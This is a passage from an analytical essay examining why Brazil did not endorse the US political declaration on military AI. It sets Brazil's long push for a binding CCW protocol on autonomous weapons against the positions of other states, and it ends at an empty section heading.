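# Why Brazil Did Not Endorse the US Political Declaration on Military AI

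## The US declaration and the case for it

Brazil has not endorsed the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of voluntary guidelines for armed forces that use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States launched the declaration in February 2023, and close to 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. The list that the State Department published in November 2023 includes 46 states, counting the United States, but not Brazil. In March 2024 The Blaze, an American news site, listed Brazil among the states that had not endorsed it, along with China, Russia, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia. There is no record of Brazil endorsing the declaration since then, or of its government publicly explaining why it has not.

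An endorsement is a public promise that creates no legal duty. A treaty binds the states that join it, so governments negotiate the wording for years and usually need their parliaments' consent. Diplomats often call a treaty, or a protocol that adds to one, a "legally binding instrument". Brazil has put its effort into a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. UN texts call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

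Most of the talks on these weapons have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework for regulating or banning excessively injurious or indiscriminate weapons (Le Poidevin, Reuters, September 2026). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can stop a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), open to all parties, has led the work since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In New York, the UN General Assembly's committee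 on disarmament, the First Committee, votes by majority, so a minority cannot block its resolutions, but they are not binding.

### From The Hague to the November text

The United States announced its declaration outside both forums, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands began this series in The Hague in 2023 to bring governments together with companies, academics and civil society. At that point the text was a US proposal for which Washington was seeking signatories. Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023) quotes Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, as saying, "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms."

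The version that states went on to endorse dates from November 2023. The original February text called for keeping AI out of the employment of nuclear weapons, as DefenseScoop reported at the time, but the November text does not mention nuclear weapons. The dropped clause came closer to a prohibition than anything that remains in the text, which is almost entirely about how armed forces should build, check and supervise their systems. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the new signatories the most momentous part of the update.

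The U.S. State Department counts ten measures in the November text, each beginning with "States should". Under these measures, armed forces should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their AI within international law, particularly international humanitarian law (the rules that govern conduct in war). Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications", including weapons, and military organisations should adopt the principles.

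Several measures concern engineering. Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use, and developers should test it rigorously against that use throughout its life cycle. If a system keeps learning after deployment, states should monitor it to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. States should also minimise "unintended" bias. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explained the adjective by noting that an armed force might deliberately bias its promotion software because it wants more officers with language skills.

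Under the other measures, personnel should exercise "appropriate care" with these systems. Anyone who uses a system, or approves its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

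The declaration covers far more than weapons. Steene and Jenks listed decision-support tools for commanders, intelligence analysis, recruitment and payroll among the "military AI capabilities" it covers.

However, the declaration does not ban any weapon or restrict any class of weapon. It refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control" but sets no standard for how much control a person must have over a particular attack, the central question in the treaty talks. It also does not provide for verification. Endorsing states undertake to release "appropriate information" on how they implement the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks made clear that the audit measure concerns a state's own defence personnel and gives outsiders no access. They also made clear that the declaration neither adds to nor alters any state's legal obligations.

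Much of the content was already American policy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", updated in early 2023, requires senior-level review of autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, before formal development and again before fielding. Steene and Jenks cited those reviews as an example of the senior oversight the declaration calls for. They traced the measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and noted that it closely resembles a NATO principle. Both men worked for the Pentagon, and Steene, its adviser on autonomous weapons policy, had helped to develop the declaration, so this account of the text's origins comes partly from one of its drafters. Endorsement meant promising roughly what the defence ministries of the United States and many of its NATO allies had already written down, so it was probably a larger step for other states.

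### Who joined

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023. Some counts give 31 because they leave out the United States. By the middle of the month there were 46, including the United States, although *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Pentagon news article, gave 47. The State Department held a first plenary meeting in March 2024, and *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, put the number of endorsers at 54. In October 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks spoke of close to 60, DefenseScoop reported.

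Support was broad among American allies. Wang, in the South China Morning Post, named Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea among the leading AI countries that had joined by mid-November 2023. Growth then slowed. In the first two weeks of that month 14 states joined, and about as many joined in the following eleven months. Of the large states outside the US alliance system, China, Russia, India and Brazil did not join.

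### The argument for voluntary rules

American officials preferred voluntary rules well before the declaration. At CCW talks in December 2021, the US official Josh Dorosin told delegates that the best way to make progress was "a non-binding code of conduct", according to Gizmodo. In the weeks after the declaration's launch in The Hague, Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023) reported the US objection to a treaty, which was that a ban would be premature and too narrow.

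There are good reasons to call a treaty "premature". A treaty that bans or restricts a weapon has to define it, and CCW parties have found this very hard. Bruun and colleagues recounted that in 2025, after more than ten years of discussions, the parties were still arguing over whether the word "lethal" belongs in the description of an autonomous weapon, and whether such a weapon must identify its targets as well as select and engage them. Some states fear that a definition without the identification requirement would cover guided missiles. A political declaration does not need a settled definition. The American one describes autonomy loosely, as a spectrum, and had 46 endorsers nine months after its launch. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that UN negotiations on binding rules could lose touch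 with what militaries are already fielding.

The objection that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be too narrow is, if anything, stronger. Software that recommends a target and leaves the attack to a person falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, so such a treaty might not cover it, even if the person approves every recommendation within seconds. The declaration's measures on training, testing and automation bias apply to this software in full. A US official told Breaking Defense (2024) on the eve of the plenary that norms were needed "across the waterfront" and that legal reviews, training and auditable methods matter in the back office as well as on the battlefield.

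The State Department also presented the declaration as a basis for exchanging best practices and building states' capacities. The March 2024 plenary drew 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsers planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. A smaller armed force buying AI systems for the first time could learn from counterparts that have already written test procedures and training courses, which a treaty would not by itself supply.

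The case for the declaration rests on the US position, reported in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), that international law already provides a framework for warfare. If that is right, the main danger is that armed forces will break existing rules because they don't understand their own systems, and the proper remedy is better testing and training. The International Committee of the Red Cross, however, holds that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons, in which case good practice cannot fill the gap.

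In *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), published on the day of the launch, the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, welcomed the proposal as a positive signal but judged it an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. A 2025 report by the UN secretary-general, summarised by Bruun and colleagues, noted the view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive efforts. The declaration's drafters seem to have expected this worry. The text commits endorsers to promote the measures in other forums "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" there, so on paper a state could endorse it and still campaign for a treaty.

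The argument from speed is also somewhat suspect. The CCW is slow partly because it needs consensus, which the United States, among other states, has withheld. In September 2026, three diplomats told Le Poidevin that American and Russian opposition had put even a non-binding text in doubt. Voluntary rules did not bring in China or Russia either, though attracting states that would refuse a treaty should be one of their main advantages. The number of endorsers measures political support, but without verification it is weak evidence of what any armed force has changed.

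### After January 2025

A voluntary arrangement also depends heavily on its sponsor's interest, and American interest faded after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Washington has announced neither a withdrawal from the declaration nor a renewed commitment to it. The State Department has merged the arms control bureau that issued the original text into a new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. DiNanno (2026) called the merger "long overdue" in Senate testimony. By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn were writing about the capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggesting that REAIM take over some of it.

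US votes at the UN moved the same way. The United States supported the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons but voted against its successor in December 2025. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the change of administration. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. That resolution's only concrete step was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, so US opposition was not limited to treaties.

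Support for the REAIM summits' outcome documents fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. About 60 countries, including the United States, had supported each of the documents from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. This time 35 of the 85 states attending signed up, and both the United States and China declined. Dawn reported that the 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and robust testing and training. Much of this is already in the American declaration. Delegates blamed some of the reluctance on strained relations between the United States and Europe, while Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies.

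The United States still supports voluntary rules. The Straits Times reported that, before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, it proposed a five-year mandate for talks towards a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Later that week, Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. Neither step is part of the 2023 declaration. Brazil could therefore have joined an active process with full American backing only between the first endorsements in November 2023 and January 2025. Its reasons for staying out must lie mainly in what it wanted then.

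## What Brazil has argued for instead

Brazil does not appear to have publicly explained why it stayed out of the US declaration. On 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, the American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, described the proposed declaration and encouraged every UN member to endorse it. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, spoke next and discussed military AI at some length without mentioning the declaration. Brazil also did not mention it in its explanation of a UN vote on autonomous weapons that autumn, in a working paper of November 2025, or in a speech to CCW parties in September 2026.

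This silence is weak evidence, because diplomats mostly read out prepared speeches and the declaration was still a proposal without endorsers in July 2023. But without a stated reason, any account of Brazil's motives is an inference. Brazil's position on autonomous weapons is much better documented. Since at least 2020, it has asked for a new CCW protocol that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

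### The 2020 working papers

Brazil set out its fullest argument three years before the declaration. In February 2020 its foreign ministry helped hold a seminar on autonomous weapons at the Naval War College in Rio de Janeiro, and in August the government sent two working papers to the expert group. *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published by the ministry's foundation, FUNAG, reprints both papers.

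The first paper deals largely with timing. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were already in service when states agreed treaties on them, but autonomous weapons were still developing. Brazil called it "meaningless" to wait for them to develop further before negotiating, because negotiations would become irrelevant once the technology passed certain thresholds. The United States also thinks the technology is moving fast, but it concludes that a treaty would be premature. Brazil partly addressed the risk of writing bad rules early by suggesting that the parties to the protocol could meet regularly to assess and adapt it. That would help only if they could agree on the changes, and the CCW's record of reaching agreement is not encouraging.

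Brazil also argued that existing humanitarian law cannot ensure fully responsible use of autonomous weapons and lacks adequate means of enforcing its own principles, such as distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain). The protocol could create a general duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a standard that still has no agreed definition. It could also include verification, which the US declaration does not. Brazil wanted to avoid creating asymmetries between "haves" and "have nots", and it insisted that the laws of war do not hamper strategic competition or technological development.

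However, Brazil also supported voluntary measures. The same paper listed political declarations, corporate codes of conduct and shared military doctrines among the methods that could help "besides legal texts". It encouraged states to exchange national directives, best practices and procedures for reviewing the legality of new weapons, and it proposed that meetings of defence ministers or heads of state issue political declarations on compliance with humanitarian law. Much of this resembles what the United States offered in 2023, but Brazil wanted the voluntary work to build confidence for a treaty, which the paper calls the "ultimate goal". So it is hard to argue that Brazil stayed out of the US declaration simply because it was a political declaration.

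The second paper addresses the problem of definition, which has given treaty sceptics one of their better arguments. Brazil warned of a "conceptual trap", in which states argue about definitions and never get to the rules. It wanted the expert group to adopt a short definition from the Red Cross and SIPRI that covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Brazil then rather weakened its case by proposing to add a description of an "intelligent" weapon that recognises patterns in combat and learns to make its own decisions. An older missile-defence system that follows fixed rules would meet the short definition but not the longer one. The paper's claim that autonomous weapons are "essentially unpredictable in the long run" has the same weakness, because it assumes they can keep learning and rewrite their own programming, which not every autonomous weapon can do.

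Brazil's argument about control is stronger. Brazil distinguished human judgement from human control. Judgement meant the discernment of people in the chain of command, based on their training, doctrine and reading of the situation. Control meant operating the weapon itself, including being able to supervise it, override it and stop an attack. Brazil thought the two were linked but that judgement alone was not enough. A commander may make a sound decision to launch a weapon that then attacks something the commander did not intend. The commander's good faith does not prevent the harm, and it may be unclear who is accountable.

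Brazil gave the example of a weapon with manual, semi-automatic and fully automatic modes, where a supervisor would have to enter a password to switch it to fully automatic. The password would tie a named person to the decision to let the weapon act alone, though it would not make the weapon more accurate. By Brazil's reasoning in 2020, the US declaration leaves out the most important thing, a standard for control over an attack.

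### Brazil in 2023

Brazil chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023, under Ambassador Flávio Damico, so it was running the Geneva talks when the United States launched its declaration in The Hague. Days later, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Belén, Costa Rica, and issued a communiqué calling for the urgent negotiation of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The communiqué came months before the first states endorsed the US declaration.

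Jair Bolsonaro was president when Brazil sent the 2020 papers, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office in January 2023. Their foreign policies were very different, so the continuity on this subject suggests a settled view in the foreign ministry more than one president's preference.

At the July 2023 Security Council debate, Secretary-General António Guterres said a forthcoming policy brief would call for states to conclude a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law. DeLaurentis then presented the voluntary declaration. Danese's speech was closer to Guterres's position, though it did not use the words "legally binding". Danese said Brazil had been "consistently guided by the concept of meaningful human control" and called for swift work on regulations and "robust norms" for autonomous weapons.

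Parts of the speech would have fitted the US declaration fairly well. Danese wanted transparency and accountability throughout the life cycle of military AI, and weapons that operate without bias. He also warned against linking nuclear weapons to AI, the subject of the clause the Americans later dropped.

Danese differed most clearly from the Americans on which forum should discuss AI. He thought it premature to see AI mainly as a security matter, because its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses, and he did not want the fifteen-member Security Council to dominate the discussion. He considered the General Assembly, "with its universal composition", the best place for a long-term discussion of AI. He also called the United Nations the only organisation capable of the global coordination that AI needs. By that reasoning, a process that a single government started outside the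 UN could not provide this coordination, although Danese did not say so about the declaration.

That autumn the General Assembly's First Committee voted on draft resolution L.56, which asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. Brazil voted yes, but its support was fairly cautious. In its explanation of vote, it said that the expert group "might benefit from fresher views coming from a wider audience". It added that the group was already open in practice to observer states, the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations, apparently to counter the idea that New York was more inclusive than Geneva.

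In its explanation, Brazil described a division among states. Some believed that innovation would outpace diplomacy and wanted "a more direct route" to a treaty. Others had ambitions to develop such weapons and wanted to understand their possibilities before accepting constraints. Brazil did not name any state in either group or say where it stood itself. Its working papers place it with those in favour of a treaty, but the explanation reads more like the report of a chair who has had to deal with both sides. Brazil also showed some pride in the result, saying it was "not a minor achievement" that the expert group had agreed by consensus on a framework combining prohibitions and regulations.

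Brazil wanted to wait for the CCW's own meeting that November to set the group's new mandate. It chose to protect the Geneva process even though the General Assembly might have moved faster. This achieved little for Brazil at first, since the mandate the parties agreed on did not commit anyone to a treaty.

### The rolling text and its two tiers

The group's next chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced what became known as the rolling text in 2024. He drafted this set of elements for a possible instrument from states' proposals and revised it after each round of talks. This let delegations argue over particular sentences instead of repeating general positions. Brazil also took part in the General Assembly's informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists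 Brazil as a speaker after the expert group chair's briefing and in the sessions on security and ethics.

By September 2025 Brazil thought the text was ready for negotiations. With Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, it drafted the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (Brazil, 2025), which a Brazilian delegate read out in Geneva. The statement had the support of 39 CCW parties, including Brazil, and three observer states. Supporters included Germany and France, which had also endorsed the US declaration, as well as Pakistan and Mexico. By the time Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted the statement as a working paper in November, 42 parties supported it, about a third of the CCW's membership.

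The signatories mainly argued that the rolling text, though unfinished, was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". They thought the group could settle most of the remaining differences before its mandate ended and leave the rest to the negotiators. The working paper refers only to "an instrument", without specifying a treaty, which probably made it easier for some governments to sign. But in its own paper for the same meeting, Brazil (2025) repeated its commitment to a "legally-binding instrument".

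Both papers praised the rolling text for its "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of the others. The Red Cross has a well-known version of this approach. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to attack people directly, and to regulate the rest, as Estado de Minas' *Países chegam a acordo sobre como definir armas autônomas* (2026) reported.

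A hypothetical example of a weapon in the prohibited tier is a drone that searches a city for people to attack and changes its definition of a target as it learns. The commander who launches it can't know whom it will strike, and activating it more carefully or training the operator better wouldn't solve this.

A missile-defence battery that fires automatically would belong in the regulated tier. Nobody has time to approve each shot, and requiring approval would make the battery useless. Brazil accepted this in 2020, saying that defensive systems could have more flexibility because they protect soldiers and civilians from attacks that leave little time to respond. It wanted tighter human control over offensive operations, especially in populated areas.

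The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is an attempt to put this into a rule. People must always exercise judgement and control, but the form depends on the weapon and the situation. With the missile battery, they might decide where and when to switch it on, restrict it to incoming missiles, and keep an operator on hand to shut it down. An attack on a building in a town would call for much closer involvement, perhaps with someone checking the target immediately beforehand. This allows one rule to cover very different weapons. The risk is that each armed force will decide for itself what is appropriate, which is also a problem with the US declaration. A treaty would have to define the minimum level of judgement and control more fully to differ much from the declaration in practice.

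The formula was a compromise for Brazil. In 2020 it had called human control the only concept that could ensure responsible use, and had wanted the group to set aside "human judgment" as too subjective. Five years later it was promoting a text that combined the two terms. Brazil still used its older language at the First Committee in October 2025, where it said that the use of force must always be subject to "meaningful human control and oversight" and asked other delegations to support that year's resolution on autonomous weapons.

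Brazil's case depended on the CCW, but in the November 2025 paper it also complained that procedural disputes had prevented substantive discussion at the CCW's annual meeting for the third year in a row. Its diplomats were losing patience with consensus elsewhere too. Moretti (2026), in *Statement by the Brazilian Deputy Permanent Representative*, told the UN Disarmament Commission in April that states using consensus to obstruct its work would only cause others to abandon the practice. Moretti still called the United Nations "the right forum" for emerging technologies, including AI, and said that humans must retain full control over military systems.

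### The 2026 Review Conference

The rolling text became weaker as the deadline approached. Early in 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants noticed that language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing and wanted it restored. It was still absent from the expert group's final report, adopted in September. The following week, Austria told the other parties that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

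Brazil assessed the report at the same meeting, which was held to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference in November. It called the report "an important breakthrough" because it recognised that control and human judgement are central and included measures to implement them. Brazil also objected that the text had lost the three requirements and, according to the United Nations transcript, that the language on prohibitions had been diluted. The report did not recognise that existing law forbids weapons whose effects a user cannot anticipate or limit.

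These are serious losses for the two-tier approach. If the text does not say that unpredictable weapons are unlawful, a state could accept it and still argue that a weapon like the city drone only needs careful handling. Brazil still judged the report a firm enough basis for negotiations, for the practical reason that reopening the text would have meant more years of discussion with the governments that had weakened it.

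Brazil was less flexible about what should come next. It called merely continuing the group's existing mandate "not an acceptable outcome". If the conference extended the group, Brazil wanted it to have a clear mandate to negotiate, and it wanted the result to be a legally binding new protocol. Negotiations had wide support. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them CCW parties. At the September meeting, Singapore urged caution, arguing that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons did not join it. This is a real difficulty for Brazil's position. A treaty can still influence states outside it by setting a standard that their allies and suppliers have to follow, but this benefit would be slower and less certain than Brazil's papers suggest.

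The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate for a treaty. The parties committed to further talks to draw up new rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be binding. *Países vão negociar regulamentação de robôs assassinos até 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while others, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

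The outcome was at best a partial success by the standard Brazil had set in September. The talks now have new rules as their stated aim, which goes further than collecting more elements, but they lack the clear mandate for a binding protocol that Brazil had asked for. Brazil did not block the deal, although the CCW's consensus rule would have allowed it to.

Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Brazil had not taken that position in September. It said that the CCW offered "the best path" to meaningful regulation, and that states could not postpone the goal indefinitely.

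## How Brazil compares with other states

Brazil wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons and did not endorse the US declaration. Many other states that wanted a treaty did endorse the declaration, so this position does not by itself explain Brazil's decision. The table sorts Brazil and ten other states by whether they supported a treaty and whether they endorsed the declaration.

| | Wants a treaty | Resists a treaty |
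|---|---|---|
| **Endorsed the declaration** | Austria, Ireland, Italy, Panama | United States, Israel |
| **Did not endorse** | **Brazil**, Mexico, Pakistan | Russia, India |

China did not endorse the declaration either, but the ban it supports is so narrow that it fits neither column of the table. In March 2024, The Blaze listed Israel among the states that had not endorsed the declaration, but Israel had joined by October, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024), which checked archived copies of the official web page.

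### States that resist a treaty

Russia, India and Israel all resist a treaty but have little else in common on this subject. Russia wants states to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons before they discuss any rules, as Bruun and colleagues reported in SIPRI's 2025 yearbook. Brazil called a very similar approach a "conceptual trap" in 2020. Since states are not close to agreeing on a definition, Russia's condition would in practice delay the rules indefinitely.

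Russia also disagrees with most states about what existing law forbids. In 2024 most of the expert group accepted that an autonomous weapon is unlawful if nobody can reasonably anticipate or control its behaviour and effects, but Russia and a few others did not.

Russia's complaints about process sound more like Brazil's. Russia voted against a 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI, saying that the text could fragment existing talks, such as the expert group's, and that it reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. Brazil's ambassador had also argued, in 2023, for discussing AI in forums where every state has a seat. But Brazil wanted those discussions to produce new rules, which Russia has mostly opposed. Russia also had reason to avoid an American initiative in 2023 regardless of principle, because the United States was arming Ukraine. The organisers of the 2024 REAIM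 summit in Seoul did not invite Russia, because it had invaded Ukraine.

India's argument is closer to the American one. It has called a treaty premature and wants to keep the subject in the CCW, where it can block any decision. But it also declined to join a voluntary text, the Blueprint for Action, after attending the Seoul summit that produced it. India probably wants to avoid limiting its choices while it develops its own forces, though this is an inference from its avoidance of both binding and voluntary texts.

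Israel accepts voluntary rules more readily, as long as they are general. In a 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general on military AI, Israel asked for a "pragmatic, balanced and incremental approach". It argued that AI could help armed forces comply with humanitarian law and should not be "negatively stigmatized". The measures it recommended, including legal reviews and oversight by senior officials, follow the US declaration almost word for word.

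In the expert group, Israel opposed firm limits such as keeping autonomous weapons out of areas where civilians are present. Britain and Germany took the same view, arguing that whether an attack is lawful depends on its context. The declaration contains no such limits, so endorsing it required little that Israel did not already accept. But Israel did not join the Seoul Blueprint, which is also voluntary.

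Türkiye and Russia both object to treaty talks because they consider an agreed definition a precondition for discussing regulation. Türkiye had nevertheless endorsed the declaration by November 2023, while Russia did not endorse it.

### China's narrow ban

Unlike Russia, China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the ban would cover little. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China gave five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, it carries out its whole task without human intervention, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions or targets, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expected.

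If a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under China's proposed ban, almost none will. The ban would not cover a drone that searches a city for people to attack if the operator could call it back. China puts weapons that stay under human control in a separate, acceptable category, so its proposal looks a little like the two-tier approach. But Brazil wants the first tier to cover unpredictable weapons even if they have an off switch, and the second to contain real restrictions. China did not support the joint statement that Brazil helped to draft in 2025.

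Wang described China as "notably absent" from the declaration's endorsers. China had supported the call to action at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, so it probably objected less to voluntary rules than to who was writing them. In October 2023, two weeks before the first states endorsed the declaration, it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development and called for developing countries to have a larger voice.

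Brazil and China have similar worries about "haves" and "have nots", but China is one of the leading developers of military AI. Slow, universal talks do China very little harm because it can keep building weapons while they continue. Brazil has much less to gain from delay and has spent years trying to conclude the talks.

### Votes at the General Assembly

Votes on the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons do not clearly separate these states. In November 2023 the First Committee approved the first resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan, Austria, Ireland and the United States voted in favour. Russia and India voted against, while China and Israel abstained.

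Austria introduced the 2024 resolution with 26 co-sponsors. The resolution requested that the secretary-general hold informal consultations in New York to supplement the CCW talks, not replace them. Brazil and the United States again voted yes and Russia again voted no, but India switched to abstaining. In 2025 the United States and Israel joined Russia in voting against the next resolution, which Brazil supported.

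These results are limited evidence of which states want a treaty. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 although it opposed a treaty throughout. The early resolutions asked for reports and consultations, which a government could accept without wanting negotiations to follow. Statements and working papers in Geneva are better evidence.

### Mexico and Pakistan

Mexico is the closest match for Brazil. It is a large Latin American state that wants a treaty, supported the 2025 joint statement and does not appear among the declaration's known endorsers. In March 2024, Mexico, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland and Panama submitted a paper on bias in autonomous weapons to the expert group. Canada, Germany and Ireland had already endorsed the declaration, which includes a measure on unintended bias. Mexico was therefore willing to work with endorsing states on a problem the declaration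 addresses, just as Brazil was willing to draft a statement with Ireland.

Mexico also took a fairly strict view of existing law. In 2024 it argued, along with Austria, Pakistan and Palestine, that a weapon is unlawful if its effects cannot be explained and traced back to responsible people. The United States disagreed, warning against confusing the law with the steps that help armed forces obey it. Pakistan replied that these requirements do have a basis in humanitarian law, but that states had never had to think about them before. With older weapons, someone could nearly always say who had chosen the target. Brazil took a similar position to Mexico and Pakistan in September 2026, when it complained that traceability had disappeared from the expert group's report.

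Pakistan has campaigned for longer than either of the others. In 2013 it became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, and in May 2024 it sent the expert group a proposal for what a treaty should contain. In the talks that year, it argued that these weapons should be used only against objects and only where there are no civilians. These limits are much stricter than the "context-appropriate human judgement and control" that Pakistan and Brazil both supported a year later.

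Pakistan also has a military motive that Brazil lacks. Its neighbour and rival, India, has a far larger economy and defence budget and could probably field more autonomous weapons than Pakistan could match. A treaty could limit that advantage, but only if India joined, and India has resisted one. Brazil has no comparable rival. Its 2020 argument about "haves" and "have nots" was about a less immediate concern, the gap between technologically advanced states and the rest.

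The rivalry may help explain why Pakistan wants a treaty, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Pakistan did not endorse the declaration, since Pakistan could have endorsed it and kept campaigning for a treaty.

### States that did both

Ireland was on the U.S. State Department's list of endorsers in November 2023. Less than two years later it drafted the joint statement with Brazil, Norway and Switzerland.

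Austria has been one of the most active supporters of a treaty, but it also took on work under the declaration. Delegates at the March 2024 plenary picked it as one of five states to lead the new working groups, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). One group dealt with testing and safeguards, another with training and documentation, and the third with legal reviews, senior oversight and bias. About six weeks later, Austria hosted a conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons, which drew more than 1,000 people from 144 countries. That autumn it introduced the General Assembly resolution. Austria evidently saw no contradiction in supporting both the declaration and a treaty, and the United States voted for the resolution.

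Austria and Ireland both belong to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, so they might have found the February 2023 version of the declaration harder to accept. Bruun and colleagues reported that some states had been reluctant to support that version because they thought its clause on AI and nuclear weapons legitimised those weapons. The clause was removed before any state endorsed the declaration, so Brazil could have endorsed the declaration without accepting the clause.

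Italy is perhaps the clearest case, because it set out both positions in one document, its submission in the UN secretary-general's 2025 report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Italy wrote that it "values" the declaration and listed several of the endorsing states' commitments. It then called the CCW "by far the most suitable forum" for addressing autonomous weapons and asked for a new protocol containing both prohibitions and regulations. Apart from the passage on the declaration, most of this is consistent with Brazil's position.

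Panama also did both, and it may be a better guide to what Brazil could have done than the European states, most of which are American allies. DefenseScoop named Panama among the latest endorsers in October 2024, and the country's foreign ministry has published the text in Spanish as *Declaración política sobre uso responsable de inteligencia artificial y autonomía*. Panama helped to propose a draft CCW protocol on autonomous weapons in 2023 and later supported the joint statement.

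Brazil and Panama were among 22 states that made a joint submission included in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), another of the secretary-general's reports. Portugal and Spain, which had both endorsed the declaration, also took part.

The version of the joint statement that Brazil submitted with Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland had the support of 42 CCW parties, at least 21 of which had endorsed the declaration. Eighteen of these endorsers were on the State Department's list of November 2023. CNAS named the Dominican Republic as a signatory in March 2024, and DefenseScoop added New Zealand and Panama that October. The overlap may be slightly larger, because the declaration had 58 endorsers by the end of 2024 and published reports name only some of the later ones.

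Some of the 21 may not want a treaty, since the joint statement calls only for negotiations on "an instrument". But Austria, Ireland, Italy and Panama show that a state can want a treaty and still endorse the declaration.

The overlap is also much greater in Europe than elsewhere. Of the 20 European parties that supported the statement, 18 had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. The exceptions were Norway and Switzerland, two of the four states that drafted the statement. Of the 22 supporters outside Europe, only three are known to have endorsed the declaration. Twelve of those 22 are Latin American or Caribbean states, of which only the Dominican Republic and Panama are known to have endorsed it.

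Brazil's absence was fairly typical of Latin American states that support negotiations. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay are not among the known endorsers either, so any explanation specific to Brazil would also need to account for their absence.

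## Which explanation fits Brazil's record

Brazil has not explained its absence, so the best evidence of its motives is how it treated similar agreements. Brazil might reject voluntary texts in general, object to processes that bypass established forums, dislike the declaration's content, or want to keep its distance from American initiatives. Each motive should have kept Brazil out of other agreements too.

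### Voluntary texts

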